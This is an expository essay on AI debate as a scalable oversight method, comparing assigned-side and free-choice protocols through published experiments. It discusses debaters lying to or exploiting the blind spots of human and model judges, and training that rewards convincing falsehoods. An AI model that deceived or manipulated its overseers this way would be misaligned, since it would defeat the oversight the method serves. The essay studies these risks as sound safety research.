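# Choosing, conceding and refusing sides in AI debate

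## How an AI debate works and where the choice of side enters

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI models that know more, or reason better, than whoever has to check their work. Two models argue over a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who decides which of them won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method. The models learn from the verdicts, and the hope is that they come to give true answers because true answers are easier to defend. Researchers consider debate a form of scalable oversight, which aims to give accurate feedback on work that people can no longer check unaided.

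Any such debate needs a rule about who argues for what. In the 2018 proposal, each debater picks its own answer. Most experiments since then, as Elasky and Nakasako observe, have assigned debaters to sides, so when a question has one right answer, a debater has to argue for a wrong one. Under intermediate rules, one model may pick its answer while the other must oppose it, or a debater may be allowed to concede that its opponent is right.

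### Why a weaker judge might be enough

A person can demonstrate some tasks to a machine and can recognise when others are done well even without being able to do them, such as a robot doing a backflip, an example from Irving and colleagues. Tasks are harder to judge when an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second model could point out the flaw, but the alleged flaw might be bogus, so the first model needs a chance to reply. The exchange continues until it reaches a claim small enough for the person, acting as judge, to check.

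For example, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, is any good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero plays the best countermove it can find, the first copy answers, and the two continue to the end of the game, the novice only has to count the score.

Irving and colleagues also give an example in which Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. Settling a claim about 2³⁰⁰ numbers takes about three hundred halvings, and apart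 from the final test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

The general version treats the judge as a fast procedure H that outputs yes or no. A lone model that offers evidence x for an answer to question q succeeds if there exists an x such that H(q, x) outputs yes. With an opponent, there must exist an x such that H(q, x, y) outputs yes for every reply y. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. It assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misreads the last step, but both people and language models make mistakes.

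Experimenters have to create the gap between debater and judge artificially, and they do it in two ways. One is to withhold information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) let only the debaters read a science-fiction story, so the judge had to rely on their arguments about it. The other is to use a smaller model as the judge and show it the whole problem, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did for mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. A rule about sides may not have the same effect in both cases, because a judge without the story mostly needs information, while a judge who can see the whole problem needs help with checking.

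### Training on the verdict

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses, so neither can benefit by helping the other.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns from such verdicts. The model plays two roles. As Alice it writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and as Bob it criticises the solution. A smaller model, which the training never alters, acts as judge. It reads both and casts eight votes on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − r, so if six of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and he receives 0.25. The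 training algorithm then adjusts the model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Apart from some penalties for format and length, these rewards are the whole training signal, the information that steers the model towards one behaviour and away from another. The training uses no answer key, so if the judge takes a wrong solution for a right one, it rewards the model for the wrong solution.

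Self-play is training in which copies of one model play both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used it to train debaters on questions about short stories. The advantage is that the opponent gets stronger as fast as the model does, but there is no fixed target, because every improvement on one side changes what works for the other. At most, one can ask where the process might settle. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues (2018) hope that in every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. That depends on lies being harder to sustain than to refute, which they regard as an empirical question for each setting.

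To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. In the usual design, the consultant defends the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. Michael and colleagues (2023) used this design as their baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the model choose its side and rewarding it by how likely the judge then thinks that side is to be correct.

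### Where a rule can leave a choice

Irving and colleagues built a small website where people could try debate through a game with two possible answers. Alice and Bob both see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. The debaters may talk, draw rectangles to show the judge where things are, and reveal one pixel each. The game assigns sides at random, because two people who chose their own might both tell the truth.

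Suppose the photograph shows a cat and Bob has been assigned the answer "dog". Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot concede that, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of such a thin rectangle. They keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a single pixel that Bob cannot explain, and Alice reveals it.

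Bob's trouble came from the draw, which assigned him his answer before the debate began. This is assigned-side debate, the form that Khan and colleagues used and that Kenton and colleagues (2024) used for their main comparisons. In free-choice debate, Bob could have chosen "cat" as well, and the judge would have faced two advocates of the same answer. A protocol that allows this has to define what the verdict means when the debaters agree. In the 2018 game, the judge still names one winner, for instance the debater who said the most useful true thing. Elasky and Nakasako instead let the judge declare that both participants win or that both lose, so the debate is no longer zero-sum. In open debate, which Kenton and colleagues (2024) introduced, only the protagonist chooses an answer, and the antagonist automatically gets the other.

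Once Bob knows his side, the rules may or may not let him refuse to argue for "dog". If he refuses, the designer has to decide whether he forfeits, whether someone else replaces him, and whether the judge learns that he refused. Proposer-critic debate allows a mild form of refusal. In the version used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes a solution and a critic reads it and states whether it agrees, so a critic that finds nothing wrong doesn't have to pretend that it did. Irving and colleagues discuss another option, in which a debater claims that nobody can answer the question with confidence. They would reward this claim only when the debater argues for it successfully, because a debate that anyone can win by claiming ignorance is useless.

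Bob's last opportunity comes when Alice points to the eye. He could agree that it is an eye but keep defending his answer, since dogs have eyes too, or he could concede the debate. The rules on this also vary. The consultant's prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbids conceding or abandoning the assigned statement before the game ends. Elasky and colleagues let debaters choose their positions freely at the start but not switch mid-round. In the 2018 game, a debater with nothing useful left to say may resign, and one that replaces its argument with a new one loses.

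A debater can be allowed to concede and still have no incentive to do so. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tried two prompts for Bob, the critic, and one of them, "Honest Broker", instructs him to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws. His reward is 1 − r under either prompt, so it favours only opposition, and he loses whenever he persuades the judge that Alice is right. Anyone comparing protocols therefore has to look at the instructions and the rewards separately.

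### Reward in training and help at the time of use

People who write about debate have two different uses in mind, and the evidence often slides from one to the other.

When debate is used as a source of reward, its verdicts train the model, which can afterwards answer questions without a debate. Irving and colleagues note that at test time one can stop as soon as the debaters have stated their answers. The truth of those answers is what counts. Open consultancy, as Roger defines it, works similarly. The judge scores the model during training, but after training the side the model picks is the final answer.

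A debate can help a judge answer a question without any model changing as a result. The judge reads the arguments and decides, and the debate succeeds if the judge is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judges were people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, who assessed factual claims about the disease with the help of a debate or a consultancy.

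Much of the experimental work falls between these uses. Kenton and colleagues (2024) measured judge accuracy with debaters that had not been trained to debate, and they describe this as a proxy for a protocol's value in training. The theoretical guarantee of accurate supervision applies only once the debaters have converged under the judge's signal. Elasky and colleagues do not train any models either, but they ask whether the verdict would make a good reward label. For that purpose, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right, is especially important. Accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

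A rule about sides can work well for helping someone decide a question but badly for training a model, or the reverse. A person who has to decide today may well want to hear the best case for each answer, and assigning a model to make one of those cases does no obvious harm. In training, however, assigned sides reward the model whenever it persuades the judge of a wrong answer. The model also can't learn from the verdict which answer to give, because it didn't choose the one it defended. A researcher who had run experiments with 50/50 assignment made much the same point in a reply to Roger's post, saying that in practice the reward for winning should feed back into whatever part of the system decides the answer. If debaters choose their own sides, two of them may settle on the same true answer. That may be just what a trainer hopes for, but a reader who came for help learns only that they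 agree, which is rather weak evidence if they are copies of one model.

### The protocols side by side

Nobody can look up what a model believes, so saying that a debater "rejects" the answer it defends requires a working definition. Kenton and colleagues (2024) use the model's answer when asked the question directly as a stand-in for its belief. They took debates with assigned sides and labelled as protagonist whichever debater's side matched the model's direct answer, rather than asking debaters to choose. The table follows the same convention and records only what each protocol requires. A debater that is free to choose can still pick an answer it would not give when asked directly, if it expects the judge to prefer that answer.

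| Protocol | Who chooses the answer | Must anyone defend an answer it rejects? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned-side debate | The experimenter, for both debaters | Yes. If the debaters are copies that share a view, one of them always must |
| Free-choice debate | Each debater for itself, and the answers may coincide | No |
| Open debate | One debater; the other gets the opposite answer | Yes, the opponent, whenever it shares the first debater's view |
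| Proposer-critic debate | The proposer gives the answer; the critic agrees or disagrees | No |
| Consultancy | The experimenter, with a wrong answer half the time | Yes, whenever the assignment goes against the model's own answer |
| Open consultancy | The model that argues | No |

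## The case for letting both debaters choose their answers

The case for free choice starts from a rule of the 2018 game. Irving and colleagues have the debaters state their answers before they argue, and add in brackets that the two answers may be the same. If both debaters give the same answer, the judge can't pick a winner just by deciding which answer is right, and has to compare what each debater contributed.

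### Why nobody has to lie

Irving and colleagues contrast their game with court cases, where a barrister defends her client, and debating competitions, where students argue for the side the organisers gave them. In their game, both debaters choose what to argue for, so neither has the job of fooling the judge.

They see two advantages in letting both debaters choose their answers instead of assigning one to fool the judge. The designer doesn't have to specify what counts as fooling the judge, which nobody knows in advance, and neither debater is explicitly trained to deceive. They hope that training settles on two honest debaters who persuade with subtle arguments rather than misleading salesmanship. To encourage this, the designer can tell the judge to punish any misleading statement that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then ends without an answer to the original question.

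Letting both debaters choose their answers only removes situations like Bob's with the photograph of the cat, where a debater has to defend a falsehood in order to compete. A debater that fools the judge still wins, and training still reinforces whatever it did.

### Alaska, Bali and Hawaii

Debaters can choose their answers freely only in the opening. Irving and colleagues give the example of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Her answer alone doesn't help the judge much, because the judge doesn't know whether there is somewhere better. Bob then says Bali. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the debate could stop there, because Bob could beat any answer but the best by naming a better one, and Alice could win only by opening with the best destination.

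But a judge may overlook things. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening and sure of Alaska after Alice's objection, so the judge's confidence is a poor sign that the debate is over. The debate ends when one debater resigns because it doesn't believe another statement would change the judge's mind. A debater could therefore resign while still thinking its answer is better, if it saw no way to convince the judge.

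Suppose that Alice had responded to "Bali" by changing her answer from Alaska to Hawaii. Under the rules she should still lose, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. This seems harsh, particularly as Irving and colleagues themselves mention that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. They admit that the rule is unnatural for a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. But they are interested in the end point of training, where they assume that both debaters already use the best arguments available. Such a debater would have opened with Hawaii, and during training the loss gives Alice a reason to do so next time. The rule is less attractive for somebody who only wants help booking a trip today, because the verdict would go to Bali even if Hawaii were the better choice.

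This strictness keeps debates short. The full reason for preferring Bali is a large tree of points and counterpoints about beaches, flights, prices and weather, and the judge sees only one path through it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives a second path. The advocate of Alaska objects that Bali is too hot, and her opponent replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. She says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, and her opponent points out that it is January. She loses this debate too, arguably more badly than the one about passports. If she is good at choosing her best line of argument, losing over the passport is evidence that she would also have lost over the weather, so the judge never needs to hear about the weather. Letting debaters change answers whenever they got into trouble would undermine this inference. Holding them to their opening answers also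 makes lying harder, as Irving and colleagues found in a small experiment with images of digits, because a liar can no longer adapt the lie as the debate unfolds.

### What the argument depends on

Debaters who choose their own answers have a reason to open with the truth only if the truth tends to win. Irving and colleagues therefore base the proposal on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

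One of their rules should help make it true. In competitive debating, a team loses marks for every opposing argument it leaves unanswered, so teams benefit from making many arguments quickly. In the 2018 game, a debater can win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. A liar then has to keep every statement defensible, while the opponent can pick the weakest. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may not follow this rule. If Bob makes an emotionally convincing point along with a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. The rule also works badly for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, since any single piece is easy to attack. For those, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

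*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives a formal model that shows exactly how free choice depends on the central claim. Let v(a, b) be the payoff a debater can expect when it answers a, its opponent answers b, and both then argue as well as they can. If the game treats the debaters alike and randomises who speaks first, then v(b, a) = −v(a, b), so two debaters with the same answer each expect zero. Let t be the true answer. If v(t, a) > 0 for every false answer a, a debater that answers falsely loses to one that answers t, and the only equilibrium is for both to answer t. But if v(f, t) > 0 for even one false answer f, both answering t is no longer an equilibrium, because either debater could gain by switching to f. If f also beats every other answer, both debaters end up giving the false answer f.

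An answer's truth affects this calculation only through v, which is how well the answer does in front of the judge. Free choice lets debaters be honest, but whether honesty helps them win depends on the judge's ability to recognise a good refutation.

A lie that can be refuted in principle may also take too much work to refute. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) write that the original framework assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which grows too fast with the size of the problem for any real computer to keep up. They designed protocols in which the honest strategy needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. This removes one way the central claim could fail, but only in a formal setting with a judge who checks the last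 step correctly.

With real judges, researchers have to look for counterexamples. *Writeup*, a progress report on later work on debate, suggests that one would consist of a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably wins. Such a strategy would count directly against free choice, because a debater that found it would have no reason to choose the true answer.

### When both debaters give the same answer

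If the central claim holds and telling the truth is the winning strategy, strong players should normally agree, since anyone who disagrees with a true statement will lose. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* includes a version of the game in which the judge may declare a tie, and ties should be common in it for the same reason.

If ties are not allowed, debaters who choose the same answer still compete over their reasons. Suppose both recommend Bali to a traveller. One praises the beaches, and the other warns that the traveller needs a passport soon and explains how to get one in two weeks. The second has arguably said the more useful true thing and should win. Irving and colleagues hope that each debater will therefore look for details or counterarguments that the other missed. What debaters learn to look for depends on whether the judge cares more about hearing a better argument or seeing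 flaws exposed, and Irving and colleagues expect this to strongly affect how imperfect debaters behave.

A different way of scoring can remove the competition altogether. Kovařík and Carey analyse a simplified game, feature debate, in which the answers are numbers between 0 and 1 and the debaters argue by revealing facts. If J is the judge's final belief, the first debater's score is

u₁ = |J − a₂| − |J − a₁|,

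so it does well when its own answer is close to J and its opponent's is far away. When a₁ = a₂, the score is zero whatever either of them reveals. The debaters still have a reason to choose a good answer, but once they find that they agree, they have no reason to argue well.

Irving and colleagues also foresaw that agreement between debaters might not last through training. As both debaters learn to be honest, they also learn to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they may forget how to expose lies, and one of them can then go back to lying and win for a while. A common remedy in self-play is to keep a pool of opponents from different stages of training, so that the model continues to meet liars, but Irving and colleagues note that this doesn't always work. They know of no theory that implies self-play should converge stably, and they base what hope they have on its success in games such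 as Go.

### The objection to training models on wrong positions

Elasky and Nakasako returned to free choice in February 2026, arguing that assigned sides are bad for alignment because one doesn't want to train models to argue deliberately for wrong positions. Their argument concerns the model that training produces, whatever the judge concludes, whereas the 2018 argument mostly concerned the game's equilibrium. They don't spell out the mechanism, but presumably the worry is that a model repeatedly rewarded for persuasively defending answers it believes are false may carry the habit into other work.

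Some experiments require debaters to do more than defend a single false statement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a debater defending a false statement also had to keep its arguments consistent with a general false stance on the topic. A debater that follows such a rule well is practising how to make a falsehood coherent.

It is unclear how much weight this objection deserves. Elasky and Nakasako trained no debaters, so they argue that assigned sides do harm but don't measure how much. When they wrote, they knew of no published work that trained language-model debaters by reinforcement learning with a weak judge. They also don't treat the objection as decisive, since they list settings with assigned sides among their next steps. The objection applies only to training.

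Elasky and colleagues add a reason that applies without training. A consultant may perform badly simply because it has to defend an answer it would not endorse, which would make consultancy look worse than it is and debate better by comparison. If every participant argues for its own position, a difference between the two protocols is better evidence of what the opponent contributes.

### Debaters who say what the judge will believe

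The main objection to free choice is that a debater who wants to win will choose the answer the judge is most likely to accept, whether or not it is true. Irving and colleagues raise this problem themselves. People have a belief bias, which means they tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that will persuade the judge otherwise. Since Bob is also free to choose, his best move may be to give the same false answer.

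Kovařík and Carey show that this can happen without a single false statement. Suppose the question in a feature debate is whether ten conditions all hold, and in fact they do. The judge initially gives each condition a 50% chance, and each debater may reveal three facts. A debater who answers "certainly" can reveal that three of the conditions hold, while the opponent reveals three irrelevant facts. The judge then puts the probability that the other seven also hold at 1 in 128. Each debater therefore does best by answering 1/128, so two debaters who are free to choose will both give a probability below 1% to something that is true. A debater who answered "certainly" instead would lose by nearly the largest possible margin.

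This judge is naive, however, and doesn't consider that the opponent would have revealed a failed condition if there had been one. The debaters also can't make general claims. In the 2018 game, Alice could say that all ten conditions hold and challenge Bob to name one that doesn't, and he would be unable to. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that such claims seem critical to debate's success and that their simple model leaves them out.

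Another of their examples is harder to dismiss. Some misleading objections are quick to make and slow to answer, so a dishonest debater with enough of them could stall, defending a bad answer until the judge runs out of patience. Alice's point about the passport is one such objection. Bob needed a whole turn to answer it, and Alaska would have won if the debate had ended one statement earlier.

Irving and colleagues reply that whether debate works depends on how good the judge is. They infer from their analogy with complexity theory that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. They don't claim that people are above this threshold. In case people are below it, Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, or changing their instructions. Different instructions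 might help because people score higher on science tests when asked what they know rather than what they believe. It may also be enough to find out which questions people can't judge and not use debate for those.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives a less reassuring version of the same idea, in which debate amplifies the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust may reach conclusions that nobody could have reached alone. A judge who happily accepts misleading evidence may end up more biased than before, because the best strategy against such a judge is to exploit that weakness. The threshold between these two kinds of judge also rests on intuition.

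This reply to the objection is honest but incomplete. It replaces a doubt about debaters with a requirement that judges must meet. In a summary of the proposal for OpenAI's website, Irving and colleagues conceded that people might not meet it, either because they aren't smart enough or because they will believe whatever they want to believe. Language models acting as judges may also fail. In Elasky and Nakasako's tests, where all debaters chose their own answers, the judges were too ready to accept a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong.

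## The case for assigning sides

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, but in their experiments they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. They still thought the best outcome was two honest debaters. They reasoned that if an honest player beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained until it plays optimally would become honest even if it were free to lie.

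The case for free choice depends on the same condition, which Kovařík and Carey write as v(t, a) > 0 for the true answer t and every false answer a. But measuring v(t, a) requires someone to defend a, and a debater who knows the truth might never volunteer to do so. Assigning the false answer is the simplest way to find out how well it does.

### The digit game

Irving and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Both players see the image, but the judge doesn't. The players take turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total, and may only reveal pixels that are part of the pen stroke. Neither player can misreport a pixel, but the liar can pick ones that would fit a different digit.

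The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. They didn't train the players. Each player chose its moves by a search that simulated 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would rule on them.

In one version of the game, the liar names a false digit at the start, and the judge only compares that digit with the true one. In the other, the liar doesn't commit to a digit and wins if the judge's best guess is any wrong digit. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over games where the honest player moves first and games where the liar does.

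| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Liar can adapt its claim | Liar must commit to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The judge did better with pixels from a debate than with random ones, even though a liar had picked half of the debate pixels. Making the liar commit to a digit in advance raised the judge's accuracy by another 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. If the liar has claimed that the digit is a 2, the honest player only needs to reveal pixels that a 2 wouldn't have. Without such a claim, the honest player has to rule out nine digits with two or three pixels, while the liar waits to see which still look possible.

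This is good evidence for the rule that a debater who changes its answer loses, but it isn't evidence that assigning sides works better than free choice, because both versions required one player to lie.

Even with six pixels and a committed liar, some lie also beat the honest player on about one image in nine, and on those images a debater who was free to choose would have had a reason to lie. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule about pixels, which kept the honest player from disproving an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. They could see this weakness because they had made one player search for lies that work.

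"AI Safety via Debate" reports only informal tests of the cat-and-dog game. Players who knew the game found lying extremely difficult, and the honest player usually won.

### Why experimenters balance right and wrong answers

Later researchers mostly kept the assigned sides, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) described assignment as the practice in previous work. One practical reason is that an experimenter who wants to know whether an opponent helps the judge needs the debaters to disagree. If they can choose sides, two people may both tell the truth because they prefer to. Two language models may do the same, especially when they are copies of one model.

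Another reason to assign sides is that a model's own choice of side may not be trustworthy. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, described debates with assigned sides. An audience member objected that people don't usually look for the truth this way. In peer review, for example, an author argues for a claim she believes, and the reviewer may play devil's advocate but doesn't have to argue for something he thinks is false. Bowman replied that peer review works because we can generally believe people when they tell us which side they are on. He didn't want to assume that a language model picks the side its evidence best supports. He compared debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect, though he expected models to get more leeway once debates moved on to open-ended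 questions.

Bowman's reply is a good reason to distrust a model's choice of side, but we can still let it choose. Roger, for example, lets the model choose in open consultancy and uses the judge's verdict to train that choice.

In the first reply to Roger's post, a researcher who had worked on such experiments gave a separate reason for the 50/50 split between right and wrong answers. Suppose an experimenter compares debate with a model that picks its own answers and is right 90% of the time. A judge who always agrees with the model will also be right 90% of the time, without having supervised anything. A judge of a debate between two assigned answers starts at 50%, so debate might score lower even if its arguments were far more informative. If both methods start at 50%, the experimenter can compare their final accuracies directly.

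Even odds also make a difference between the methods easier to detect, because they leave the judge more to learn. The researcher added that unequal odds might make it harder for human judges to match their confidence to their accuracy. There was also no obvious alternative for debate at the time, because nobody on the project had got debate training to work and untrained debaters gave no clear probabilities for their answers.

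The researcher chose 50/50 consultancy only to measure how useful the methods were, and wrote that they wouldn't want to use it to get answers from an AI system. But once a model is mostly reliable, its judges may stop paying attention. One remedy is to concentrate supervision on the cases where the model tends to be wrong, which might bring something like even odds back in practice.

### Debates between people

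*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* is an early example of the balanced design. Its 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, debated difficult reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Michael and colleagues paired each correct answer with the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often chosen as the best distractor, then assigned the two answers to the debaters at random. Debaters could quote short passages, which the website marked as genuine. The judge saw the two speeches in a round only after both had arrived, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which answer was wrong.

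After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's final score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer at the end and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1.

This formula shows how much the 50/50 rule matters. Suppose a consultant picked its own answers and was right 90% of the time. A judge who knew this could report 90% confidence in every answer and stop immediately, for an average score of 0.9 log₂(0.9) + 0.1 log₂(0.1), or about −0.47. The judges of the debates between people averaged only −0.89, so this judge would have outscored them without reading any arguments. When the consultant is wrong half the time, however, a judge who ignores the arguments can't average better than −1.

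When people did the arguing, judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The debates were about a third shorter. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant who had reason to withhold it, whereas an opponent in a debate could have quoted it.

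The mistakes in debates were different. In 46% of them, the debater with the correct answer had failed to use important evidence, and in a quarter, the judge had stopped after a single round. A co-author who comments online as phone.spinning thought more careful judges could have avoided many of the debate errors fairly easily, but not the consultancy errors, citing two of the paper's authors who had judged 36 debates between people and got them all right.

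These results call for some caution. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancy baseline in June, and the set of debaters changed over those months. They also point out that the debaters with wrong answers may have missed better lies, in which case accuracy would be lower than 84% against stronger opponents. And assigning a debater the correct answer doesn't guarantee honest arguments, since at least one who had it lied on purpose because lying seemed like the best way to win.

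When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

### Debates between more persuasive models

Khan and colleagues did find a difference with language models. They used the same kind of question and had two copies of a model debate for three rounds. They generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one another model rated most convincing. They ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, so that consultancy and debate had the same 50/50 odds.

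| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael told Quanta Magazine that Khan's team had basically got the models good enough at debating that one could start to see results.

Assigning sides also let Khan and colleagues measure how much having the correct answer helps a debater. In their tournament, models debated each question twice, swapping answers the second time, so that a model wouldn't look skilled just because it had drawn the easier answer. They gave each model two chess-style ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. Models were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. As a result, when copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if the model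 was more persuasive.

With consultants, by contrast, selecting for persuasive arguments helped wrong answers more than correct ones, and the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more to gain from learning to defend wrong ones.

The best argument for assigning sides as a research method is probably that it lets experimenters test whether lying gets easier or harder as models improve, which requires making some models lie. If the debaters had chosen their own answers, capable models would presumably have picked the correct one most of the time, and there would have been little data on how persuasive they are when wrong.

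The result may not carry over to other settings. The judges could trust the quotations because software checked them against the story. Khan and colleagues note that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell. The models had also been trained in ways that tend to make them honest, so it is unclear whether debate would work as well with models inclined to deceive.

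### Judges who start with a mistaken belief

The judges in both experiments knew almost nothing about the stories beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro et al., 2026) used real topics, which judges could already have mistaken beliefs about. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, with ten pairs of statements on each and one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of at most 100 words.

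The rules for these debaters were especially strict, requiring the model to stick to a general position on the subject in both debate and consultancy. For example, one false statement is that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research rather than restricting an existing market. A debater defending it has to argue consistently with the view that such aircraft never existed. Carro and colleagues added this requirement because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. So even assigning sides may not be enough to make two models disagree.

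The judges answered before and after the debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no real change. The comparison isn't quite even, because the debate group started about ten points lower and had more room to improve. Also, 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. People did better as a group, where weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

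After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different statement on the same subject, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data give no real support for that claim.

The results for model judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no particular prior belief, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The fall could be chance (p = 0.068), but it illustrates a risk of assigning sides when debate is meant to help a judge. A judge who would already be right 85% of the time has little to gain from a debate, and half of what it reads is the best available case for the false statement.

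### Rewarding convincing falsehoods

The most serious objection to assigned sides is that they reward a debater who is given the wrong answer for making it convincing. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a debater's score was log₂ of the final probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. A debater with the wrong answer scored about −3.3 if the judge gave it a 10% chance, and −0.15 if the judge gave it 90%. This incentive is harmless when a student is competing on a leaderboard, but it may not be when the debater is a model and the score is its reward in training.

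Bowman was planning to train debaters this way, with a reward based on the judge's confidence in the assigned answer. Another audience member asked whether the game's equilibrium would be the one that best exploits the judge's blind spots, since one debater is always arguing for a wrong answer. In that case, the models would learn to exploit the same weaknesses in people generally.

Bowman agreed that this was a real worry. He saw debate as a last resort for verifying safety, or for checking whether other ways of getting truthful answers work, and didn't want to turn it into a product for the public. This use might only need a small group of heavily trained judges. He suspected that a careful judge would eventually stop falling for a fallacy if opponents kept pointing it out. He said that "none of this works" if there are weaknesses that no amount of practice can remove.

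Bowman also had early results from Anthropic, where a team had trained debaters based on Claude 2 to write one essay for each side. The debaters got better at winning with either answer, and the judge also became more accurate, so in this case the better lies didn't outweigh the better arguments for the truth. However, the judge was another version of Claude 2 that the team had trained on the correct answers, and Bowman described the absolute scores as still not great. An accurate judge also doesn't rule out Elasky and Nakasako's worry about what happens to the debater.

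Another reply is that researchers can test a debate protocol without using it to train anything. The usual test is sandwiching, which the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* calls the dominant paradigm. Nobody can check a judge's answer to a question that no human can answer, so researchers give a non-expert questions that experts can answer and see whether the protocol brings the non-expert up to the experts' level. They assign the false side to see what happens, as car-safety engineers stage crashes. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues never used the verdicts to update their debaters, so they didn't train any model to lie.

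I find no fault with this reply as a defence of those experiments, but it limits what one can conclude from them.

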